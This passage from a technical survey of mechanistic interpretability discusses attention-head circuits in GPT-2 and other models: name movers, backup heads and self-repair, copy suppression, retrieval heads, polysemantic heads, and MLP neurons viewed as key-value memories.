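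The third test, minimality, checked whether each head matters when some set of other heads is absent. Every head passed, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. The analysis excluded the MLP blocks. The model could still do the task when any one block other than the first was missing, but it failed when all the blocks after the first were missing.

### The same heads in other tasks

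The heads that handle sentences about Mary and John probably serve other tasks too. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model in the same family, and found all of its main parts. They then compared it with the circuit for a task called Colored Objects. In this task, the model sees one worked example, then reads that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on the table, and has to give the color of the pencil.

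Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage and counted 32 that mattered for at least one of the two tasks, of which 25 (78%) mattered for both. The same kinds of head detected a repeated word (a name in one task, "pencil" in the other), and mostly the same movers copied the answer. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover were important only for the name task, and three "content gatherer" heads only for the color task. The content gatherers attend to the object in the question so that the movers can find the right color.

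GPT-2 Medium had only 49.6% accuracy on Colored Objects, though it always answered with one of the three colors on the table. Its inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colors alike. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The rise is weak evidence, because the experimenters had supplied the information about which colors were wrong. The change in the movers is stronger evidence, because their attention to wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled, as the analysis of names would predict.

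This much overlap is not typical of any two tasks, and Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy. The task of producing a year later than a given one shared only 3 of its 18 components with the name circuit. The task of naming a country's capital shared four of its seven mover heads with both main tasks, but only 4 of its 16 components overall, because it relied heavily on early MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten heads with the strongest direct effects were the same for the name and color tasks, and in GPT-2 XL none were. Four of XL's top ten heads for names still acted as movers in both tasks, which suggests that a function can recur across tasks even when the most important heads differ.

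The circuit also has to handle sentences that break the rule Wang and colleagues first proposed, which was to find the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" between the two clauses, so that both names occurred twice and the rule left no name to output. GPT-2 small's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, which still makes the right name about eight times as probable as the wrong one. With a third "Mary", the difference fell to 1.23.

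The isolated circuit outperformed the full model, scoring 2.72 with two occurrences of "Mary" and 3.17 with three, because of how it was isolated. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a route into the duplicate-token heads, so ablating everything else removed the evidence that "Mary" was also repeated. The circuit could therefore suppress only "John". Nainani and colleagues restored the missing routes and searched for a new circuit from scratch with path patching. They found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. These larger circuits scored 1.62 and 0.97, slightly below the full model.

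The heads therefore kept their functions on the altered sentences, but the three-step rule was too specific a description of what they do together. Previous-token head 2.2 attended mainly to whichever name came first, which may help determine which repeated name the model suppresses. Both the model and the new circuit did better when "Mary" came first.

### What happens without the name movers

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, expecting this to reveal any similar heads they had missed. The logit difference dropped by only about 5%. Heads that had contributed little before now contributed much more, and one of the negative heads, 10.7, began to push the output toward the right name. The researchers named the eight strongest unclassified heads backup name movers. Four of these (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers, while others attend to both names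 equally or mostly to "John".

They suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family trained without dropout. The effect therefore does not require dropout, though dropout could still have strengthened it in GPT-2.

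McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed layer 18 on one prompt, the attention heads in layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than they had in the intact model. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. At middle layers, the effect restored about 70% of the lost logit.

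But much of this compensation was a different process, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. Late MLP blocks tend to lower the score of the model's current top-ranked token. Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the answer's logit and a later MLP block subtracts 1.4 in response. Deleting the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6. As a result, 70% of the layer's contribution seems to have been repaired, although nothing has taken over its function. In the Chinchilla model, other attention layers accounted for more of the compensation when early layers were ablated. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from MLP blocks that subtracted less.

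### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 does something similar to erasure, and researchers understand it better than almost any other component of a language model. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

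The weights match this description. When the head attends to a token, that same token is among the 10 it suppresses most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues also gave the head's query circuit the representation of a predicted token, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary the head's strongest match was with an earlier occurrence of that token. They then tested the account on ordinary web text. They deleted everything the head did except lower the score of earlier tokens that the model was already predicting, and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original:

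$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head deleted}}}$$

$D$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The result was 76.9%, so copy suppression alone preserved most of the head's direct effect on the output. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly, but their evidence of specialization is still stronger than the evidence for most heads, because it comes from general text. Like a psychological module, the head has a narrow function, but it responds to predictions from any earlier component, which is close to the opposite of encapsulation. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025) suggests that copy suppression also explains why some heads favor a learned fact over a contradictory statement in the prompt.

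In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary" and head 10.7 responds by lowering that name's score. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so the head suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues estimated that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation after the ablation. Most of the rest came through a different mechanism, from backup heads that had no large negative effect in the intact model but began to support the right name after the ablation.

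### Self-repair on ordinary text

The name task is narrow, and removing an entire attention layer is drastic. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated single heads in several model families, on text like the training data. They measured self-repair as how much of the ablated head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit the model recovered.

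Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the repair was rarely complete and varied widely across tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the prediction improved after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain the repair.

Rushing and Nanda found that normalization causes part of the recovery, without other heads taking over. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. An ablated head's output often pointed in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and the division enlarges what remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If ablating the head makes the scaling 2% larger, the remaining 11.5 becomes 11.73, and the logit drops by 0.27 instead of 0.5. They estimated that this rescaling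 restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

They also traced erasure to small groups of neurons. In Llama-7B, on the tokens where one late head mattered most, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer often made up for a tenth or more of the head's effect. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

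On general text, the backup name movers sometimes moved names without any ablation. Rushing and Nanda also gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began to move names. This counts against the idea that backup heads exist only to replace name movers that fail. Rushing and Nanda speculate instead that each layer improves on a running guess at the next token, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, several heads can do a given job, the earliest one usually does it, and its output reduces the later heads' response. The hypothesis can't cover every head, since in their experience models don't seem to compensate for the loss of some heads, such as previous-token and induction heads.

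### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares the model with and without a component. It can't distinguish a later component that switches on when the first one fails from one whose output always varies in proportion to the first one's signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the signal in steps to tell these two cases apart. They argue that most apparent self-repair is of the proportional kind.

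Their main experiments asked four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. Suppose a neuron has activation $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

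At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its normal value, and at $\lambda = -1$ it takes the value it has on the partner. At $\lambda = 0$ it takes the midpoint between them, which carries no information about whether the statement is true.

Any standard ablation corresponds to some value on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose which. If a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one, zero ablation corresponds to $\lambda = -2$, well past the false statement's value. If the activations are 4.5 and 4, it corresponds to $\lambda = -17$. The same ablation can therefore be moderate on one prompt and extreme on another, which may account for some of the noise in earlier studies.

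In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied these core neurons and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each downstream component $r$. To do so they replaced $r$'s activation with its value on the partner statement, at the matching dose, and recorded how much support for the correct verdict the model lost. For doses between −1 and 1, the contributions followed a straight line:

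$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes independently of the core. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how its contribution depends on the core's signal. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which reinforces the core, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight.

A counterweight with $\text{own}_r = 0.1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.4$ contributes −0.3 in the intact model, so it opposes the correct answer. Its contribution rises steadily as $\lambda$ falls, to −0.1 at $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.1 at $\lambda = 0$, and 0.5 at $\lambda = -1$. A reserve that switched on would instead have stayed at −0.3 until $\lambda$ reached some threshold, but someone who saw only the first and last values might not notice the difference. On this account, the component was opposing the core all along, and the ablation removed that opposition.

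Most of the 81 downstream components were single neurons, but some were channels of attention heads or combinations of weights. Of the 81, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This supports the claim that the coupling exists before any intervention. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that was checked, far below the estimate by Rushing and Nanda. The two results may be compatible, because swapping in a value from a similar statement does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as a deletion does.

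Ahmad and colleagues then returned to GPT-2 small and the name task. They varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured the ten heads in the last two layers that this could affect:

| Head | Role | Slope $\gamma$ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | backup, though not one of the original eight | −0.058 | yes |
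| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | no, curved |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | no, flat |
| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | no, flat |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights, and the copy-suppression head has a slope seven times as steep as the next steepest. Head 11.10 is an exception, probably because it responds to the name movers largely through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues varied 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10's response curve became a straight line.

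The law has a limited scope. The four larger models did only one task, which had a one-word answer, and the downstream components all had weights that visibly promoted or suppressed words about truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for components in general. The response levels off beyond $\lambda = -1$. The test doses of 0.5 and −0.5 lie between the fitted ones, so they show that the response is smooth but don't rule out other smooth curves. The count in GPT-2 small also depends on the analysis. All ten heads pass under the comparison method used for the larger models, though the predictions are less accurate. Two of the reachable heads fail if the fit leaves out the intact model.

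### Whether name moving is separable

If the backup heads are a reserve, name moving belongs to a group of at least 11 heads. No single head or trio can be separated from the rest, and removing the function would require removing the whole group. If the backup heads' response is instead a standing one, each head may have its own constant function, and what remains after an ablation is the combined effect of those functions on an unusual input. A small drop after ablation would then be weak evidence about whether the ablated heads were specialized. The heads would also not be independent, because the later ones would respond continuously to what the earlier ones write.

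The existing account is convincing for head 10.7, where the weights, the behavior on ordinary text and the steep slope all support it. It is much less certain for the four heads that look most like spare name movers. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded, 10.10 had a very small slope, and the intervention couldn't affect 9.0 because it is in the same layer as the heads that Ahmad and colleagues varied. Ahmad and colleagues also left the third name mover active, whereas Wang and colleagues had removed all three. Some backup heads may respond strongly only when every name mover is gone.

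Even a clear negative slope doesn't fully distinguish between the two readings. A gradual version of iterative inference, in which later heads do less of a job in proportion to how much of it earlier heads have done, would also produce negative slopes. The measurements rule out a sudden switch in the heads that follow the law, but not a gradual takeover, which differs from "releasing a standing opposition" partly in how it is described.

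For a function to be separable, ablating its heads must also leave other tasks intact, and Wang and colleagues measured the effects of their ablations only on names. Given the overlap in GPT-2 Medium, removing the name-mover heads would probably also impair the model's ability to choose colors and recall capitals. Operations such as selecting an item or copying it are therefore better candidates for separable functions than whole tasks are. Merullo and colleagues changed which item was selected by redirecting the inhibition heads, and the name-mover heads still copied whatever they attended to.

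## How many jobs one attention head does

Researchers found induction heads and name movers by choosing a task and looking for the heads that perform it. That approach reveals little about what else those heads do, or what the remaining heads do. When researchers instead survey all the heads in a model, they find that most heads do several jobs and that heads sometimes share a job.

### Removing heads until something breaks

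In 2019 two teams tested how many heads a model can lose. One team, Voita, Talbot and colleagues, studied translation models whose encoder reads the source sentence with 48 heads. Their paper, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, describes recognizable functions among the most important heads. Positional heads gave their largest weight to the adjacent word on one particular side at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads followed grammatical relations. The best head for finding a verb's object succeeded in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common distance. One head in the first layer mostly pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

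They then gave every head an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty for each open gate. An English–Russian model kept only 10 of its 48 encoder heads and lost just 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations on which the full model scored about 30. The heads with recognizable functions were removed last, but as the number of heads shrank, positional heads began to track grammar as well. Because the model was still learning, the remaining heads could take over work from the others, so the result shows how few heads are enough for the task, not how many did nothing useful at the start.

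Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining. In an English–French model with 96 encoder heads, removing a single head changed the BLEU score significantly in only 8 cases, and in half of those the score went up. But cutting the encoder to a fifth of its heads lowered the score from 36 to about 30, so many of the other 88 heads must have been doing work that another head could take over when only one was removed. Theoretical work is consistent with both specialized and redundant heads. In the toy model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), roughly one head per hidden feature has to stay, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that spreading attention over several heads reduces interference between the relations they track.

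### Retrieval heads

Some language models can find one sentence in a document of 100,000 tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, traced this ability to a small set of heads, which they named retrieval heads. Their test hides a "needle" in a long, unrelated text and then asks about it. One needle recommended a sunny day in San Francisco's Dolores Park with a sandwich. As the model writes each token of its answer, a head gets credit if its largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set for which head $h$ gets credit, then

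$$\text{retrieval score}_h = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted every head that averaged above 0.1 as a retrieval head. In each model, 3–6% of heads qualified and 45–73% scored zero. In the 2025 conference version, fewer than 1% of heads scored above 0.5.

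The score measures only attention, so the evidence that these heads cause retrieval comes from ablations. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, removing the top 20 retrieval heads cut accuracy on the needle test to 63.6%, while removing 20 random heads left it at 94.7%. The damaged model still wrote fluently, but it invented an answer, such as going to the beach. When Wu and colleagues removed only some of the retrieval heads, the model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park, which suggests that retrieval is spread across the heads.

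They also tried other tasks on Mistral-7B, an open model:

| Task | Intact | 50 retrieval heads removed | 100 retrieval heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied news article (F1) | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| Math word problems, with written reasoning (%) | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| General-knowledge exam, answer only (%) | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

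Removing the retrieval heads hurt answers drawn from the supplied text but hardly affected answers from the model's own knowledge. This is better evidence of separability than most ablations provide, because it includes a task that shouldn't depend on the removed heads. Removing 100 random heads also halved the math score, so a good part of the damage there isn't specific to retrieval.

The score doesn't separate retrieval heads from induction heads either. Once the model has written "eat a", an induction head will attend to "sandwich" in the needle, which raises its score. An induction head can't find the beginning of the needle from a question that is worded differently, but the score averages over all tokens, so it doesn't isolate this difference.

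Further training mostly preserves the set of retrieval heads. Between a base model and its chat or long-context versions, the scores of corresponding heads correlated at 0.84 or more. Between model families the correlation was close to zero, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different training. But heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so even two models with equally good retrieval heads would show little correlation.

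Later work has both subdivided and broadened the category of retrieval heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that a test for exact copying can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, and cites evidence that the heads such a test finds carry over poorly to other domains. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) ranks heads separately for fetching the next item from a list and for spreading attention over the whole list before answering. Removing the top fetching heads from Qwen and Gemma models made them worse at producing the next item, on inputs that had not been used to choose the heads. According to *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), models without their retrieval heads lose track of names, formatting instructions and their own chains of reasoning. The heads therefore seem to retrieve information from the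 model's own output as well as from the document.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, scored heads token by token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were retrieving at a typical step, and 238 retrieved at least once. The overlap between the active heads and a fixed list of the best 20 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 with a fixed list of 100. They concluded that the active heads don't simply rotate within a somewhat larger fixed pool.

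The value of 0.12 supports the opposite conclusion because it is close to the maximum possible. If 13 heads are active and all of them are on a list of 100, the value is 13/100, or 0.13. A value of 0.12 means that on average at least 12 of the 13 were on the list. Retrieval in this model does seem to shift between heads, but mostly within a tenth of them.

Lin and colleagues also removed the active heads at each step, which did far more damage than removing the same number from the fixed list. That comparison favors the active heads, because they picked those heads after seeing which token the model was about to copy. More tellingly, as they removed more active heads, other heads began to retrieve, including several from the fixed top 20. Despite this self-repair, accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 active heads were gone.

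### One head, several jobs

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction is active on only a small share of text, so a person can often describe what it responds to.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method to inspect all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained one autoencoder per layer, at a point where the outputs of the 12 heads still sit side by side in one long vector. Every dictionary direction $d_i$ therefore splits into 12 slices, and the length of slice $d_{i,h}$ indicates how much of the direction comes from head $h$:

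$$\text{share}_{i,h} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,h} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

The ten directions with the largest share were read through for each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so about 90% of the heads are estimated to do at least two different things.

Head 10.2 is a backup name mover in the name-completion circuit, but some of its directions copy a digit from earlier in the text, as in a series of captions that runs "Image 2/8", "Image 5/8". Others complete the random-looking characters in a web link. Kissane and colleagues wrote prompts for each of these two tasks and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time, without using the autoencoder. Removing head 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks. Copying names and copying digits could be the same job, but completing web links seems unrelated to either.

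The 90% figure depends on what counts as related. All ten directions of head 5.10 track the topic of the text, and the annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated. Kissane and colleagues admit that "context head" would also have been a fair label. Ten directions can also easily miss a rarer job, which could make the figure too low, so they treat an apparent single role as only weak evidence that a head has one. It seems safe to say that most heads in GPT-2 small have several jobs, but the exact share is less certain.

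Head 10.2 also shows why a head found on one task looks more specialized than it is. Suppose that in ordinary text a head copies names at 1% of positions and completes web links at another 1%. Prompts about Mary and John contain no links, so the experimenter will only see the head copy names, however many of these prompts they write. A control task would reveal the other job only if it included links, and someone who began by studying indirect objects would have little reason to test those.

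A survey can reveal more specialization as well as less. GPT-2 small has several induction heads that had seemed redundant, including 5.1 and 5.5. The directions of head 5.1 suggested that it predicts a repeat only after at least two matching tokens, and tests on random strings supported this. Its average attention to the correct token rose from under 0.3 after one matching token to over 0.7 after longer matches, whereas head 5.5 already reached 0.7 after one. In real text with longer matches, Kissane and colleagues replaced the earlier of the matching tokens. Attention to the correct token fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1 but was still 0.43 in head 5.5.

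### Units smaller than a head

If one head can hold several functions, one function might also be spread over several heads. This combination is called attention superposition, by analogy with the storage of features in overlapping directions. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer to separate these functions. The replacement has far more heads than the original, but each can write along only one direction and only a few are active at a time. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of these heads replace the 12 in a layer, with 64 active per token. They are trained only to reproduce the original layer's output.

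Many units were narrow versions of known heads. One performs induction only when the next word is "you", and it draws almost equally on two of the model's original heads. About 25% of the units were spread over more than one head in this way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers followed the sum "36+62=" and found three units that carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, so the units identify the number only together.

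The method allows only narrow units, so it would find them in almost any layer. Finding them is better evidence that attention can be described in such units than that the model is built from them. The 25% figure is more informative, because the training doesn't force any unit to span two heads.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divided the heads without training new ones. Any matrix $W$ in a head can be written as a sum of simple terms, known as its singular value decomposition:

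$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each term in the OV circuit reads the residual stream along one direction, $u_k$, and writes along another, $v_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. The three researchers gave every term in GPT-2 small a weight between 0 and 1, then trained the weights to preserve the model's predictions with as few terms as possible. On the name task, discarding 91% of the terms reduced accuracy from 79% to 70%.

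Researchers describe three directions with different roles inside name mover head 9.6. One separates names from actions, with average readings of 3.5 for words like "Mary" and −4.4 for words like "went". Another responds to names and tends to respond more strongly to a first mention than to a later one. The strongest direction responds almost exclusively to the first token of the text.

These may not be three separate jobs. The first two look like steps in a single job, finding a name to copy, and the third may only reflect the common tendency of heads to put spare attention on the first token. Singular directions are also orthogonal by construction, whereas functions in superposition would overlap. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi acknowledge that they haven't fully established what each direction causes. Their result shows that a head uses a small part of its capacity on a given task, which leaves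 room for other jobs, but the two tasks of head 10.2 are more direct evidence that heads do more than one job.

### Specialization that is good enough to use

Heads with several jobs can still be useful places to intervene. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) ranked the heads of Mistral-7B by how well a list of words accounts for each head's output. For the concept "countries", they measured how much of that output they could reproduce by combining the unembedding vectors of country names. The outputs of other heads corresponded mostly to months, numbers or nationalities.

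They then reversed the sign of the top-ranked heads' outputs. With 8 heads reversed, 0.8% of the total, the model got noticeably worse at trivia questions whose answer was a country, while reversing random heads from the same layers had little effect. Some answers to other trivia questions also got worse, though the drop was smaller, so these heads serve one concept mainly but not exclusively. Applying the same method to 32 heads that wrote offensive words reduced toxic outputs to 66% of their original number on one set of prompts and 49% on another. Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it, though, because it adds the opposite of the head's normal output.

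The duplicate-detecting heads of GPT-2 small show how far a label can depend on the test. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, compares them to Bloom filters, data structures that record which items have occurred. A Bloom filter never misses an item it has stored, but it sometimes reports a new item as an old one. Balogh found four heads that attended from a repeated word to its first occurrence with 51 to 146 times the baseline weight. No other head in the model exceeded 2.7 times. Next came the rate of false alarms on words that had not occurred before, with the length of the text held at 200 tokens:

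| Head | 5 different tokens in the context | 50 different tokens | 180 different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| 1.11 | 62.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The original study of the name circuit called head 3.0 a duplicate-token head, and so did Kissane and colleagues, based on eight of its ten directions. But it did no better than heads without that function, and Balogh reclassified it as one that attends to earlier text in general. These findings may be compatible, because a head that finds repeats very well must still attend somewhere when there are none. Head 3.0 may find repeats but lack a distinct response to new words.

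The findings on head 0.1 are harder to reconcile. It detects duplicates in the name circuit and passes Balogh's test, but its six leading directions in the survey all concern the word "of". Balogh's ablations also suggest that the duplicate-detecting heads do more than one job, since they contributed to processing new words as well as repeated ones.

The most practical case for treating the head as a unit comes from engineering. The computation required by ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention, which compresses the past into a summary of fixed size, needs less computation but is worse at exact recall. Many recent models therefore use ordinary attention in some layers and linear attention in others. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) mixed the two within each layer instead. They used activation patching on Qwen3-1.7B to identify the heads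 that matter most for retrieval, kept ordinary attention in those heads, and converted the others to linear attention. With seven linear heads for every ordinary one, the model matched the long-context performance of a design with three linear layers for every ordinary one. Like the translation models of 2019, this model was trained further, so the heads' functions could have changed. Still, choosing heads this way would hardly have helped if retrieval were spread evenly across them.

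### The head or the direction

Units finer than whole heads are better for describing functions. A direction in head 10.2 that completes links can be described more clearly than the whole head, and a "you" unit spread over two heads can't be described well at the level of heads.

Directions within a head are not independent, however, because the head has only one set of attention weights at each position. If copying a digit takes 0.9 of the weight, only 0.1 remains for a job that needs a different token. Two jobs can share a head if they rarely come up at the same position, which is probably true of captions and links, or if they read different information from the same token. Where a head attends is also harder to break up than what it copies. When He and colleagues gave their units smaller QK circuits than the original heads had, the replacement became markedly less accurate, so they kept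 full-size QK circuits and let groups of units share each one.

Separate heads don't compete for attention weight in this way, so the head remains the better unit for judging what can run in parallel. Spreading a function over two heads doesn't rule it out as a module for the workspace indicator, since Butlin and colleagues don't require modules to have dedicated components. Small size is more of a problem. The roughly 5% of heads that retrieve text could plausibly count as a specialized system, but a unit that only predicts a repeated "you" is hard to call a system, even though it is extremely specialized.

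## MLP blocks as key-value memories

The MLP block holds about two thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer layer, and the attention heads hold the rest. Geva et al. (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that each neuron in the block works like an entry in a memory, detecting a pattern in the text so far and adding a fixed response to the residual stream. Some neurons fit this description well, but there is much less evidence that a fact or any other function is confined to a single neuron.

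### Keys, values and coefficients

Geva and colleagues write the block's input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ as $K^{\top}$ and its output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ as $V$, so that both $K$ and $V$ have one row for each of the block's $m$ neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x\cdot K^{\top})\cdot V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The row $k_i$ is neuron $i$'s key, $v_i$ is its value, and the activation $f(x\cdot k_i)$ is the coefficient that scales the value.

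An older kind of network, the neural memory, stores pairs of keys and values explicitly and looks them up with a softmax:

$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(x\cdot K^{\top})\cdot V$$

The only difference is the nonlinear function. Softmax weights sum to one, so raising one memory's weight lowers the others, while $f$ acts on each neuron separately. An attention head also uses a softmax, but it computes its keys and values from the input text, whereas those of an MLP block are learned parameters that are the same for every input.

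Suppose the stream has two dimensions, with $x = (2, 1)$, and the block has three neurons. Let $f$ be ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

| Neuron | Key | Match with $x$ | After ReLU | Value | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The block adds (3, 2), and the stream becomes (5, 3). A softmax memory with the same keys and values would weight the three values by 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01 and return (0.71, 0.27). If $x$ doubles to (4, 2), the block's output doubles to (6, 4), but the softmax memory shifts weight from neuron 1 to neuron 2 and returns (0.88, 0.12). If $x$ is (−1, −2), no key matches and the block adds nothing, whereas the softmax memory's weights must still sum to one. An MLP block can therefore have any number of neurons responding strongly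 at once, including none.

All of this is true of any two-layer network, including one with random weights, so we need empirical evidence to determine whether the keys and values of a trained model mean anything.

### What activates a neuron, and what it promotes

Geva and colleagues studied a language model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten random neurons from each layer and computed each one's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data ("I", "I love", "I love dogs"). For each neuron, they kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most. Graduate students then described any pattern shared by at least three of the 25.

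The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the texts matched at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, most patterns concerned meaning. One key in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows that had no obvious wording in common.

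The claim that every key has a pattern is weaker than it sounds, because a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 texts and only one student annotated each key. The 25 strongest activations out of about 100 million are also poor evidence of what a neuron does when it is moderately active. Several patterns per key would be expected if neurons are polysemantic, although some of the patterns overlap, such as "ends with the word press" and "related to the news".

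Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and taking the token with the highest score. They compared this token with the next word in the text that activated the key most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons still had no match. For a few neurons, the token matched the next word in nearly all of the texts that activated them most. One in layer 15 promoted "part", which was the next word in 92% of its top 50 texts.

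Values may promote a kind of word rather than an exact next word. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had annotators look for themes among the 30 tokens that each value promotes most. In the Wikipedia model, 55% of these tokens belonged to a theme, compared with 23% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 value promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi", and another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom". Readable values appeared in all layers, not just the upper ones. Increasing the weight of ten chosen values cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half, which is some causal evidence for this view.

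### Hundreds of neurons at once

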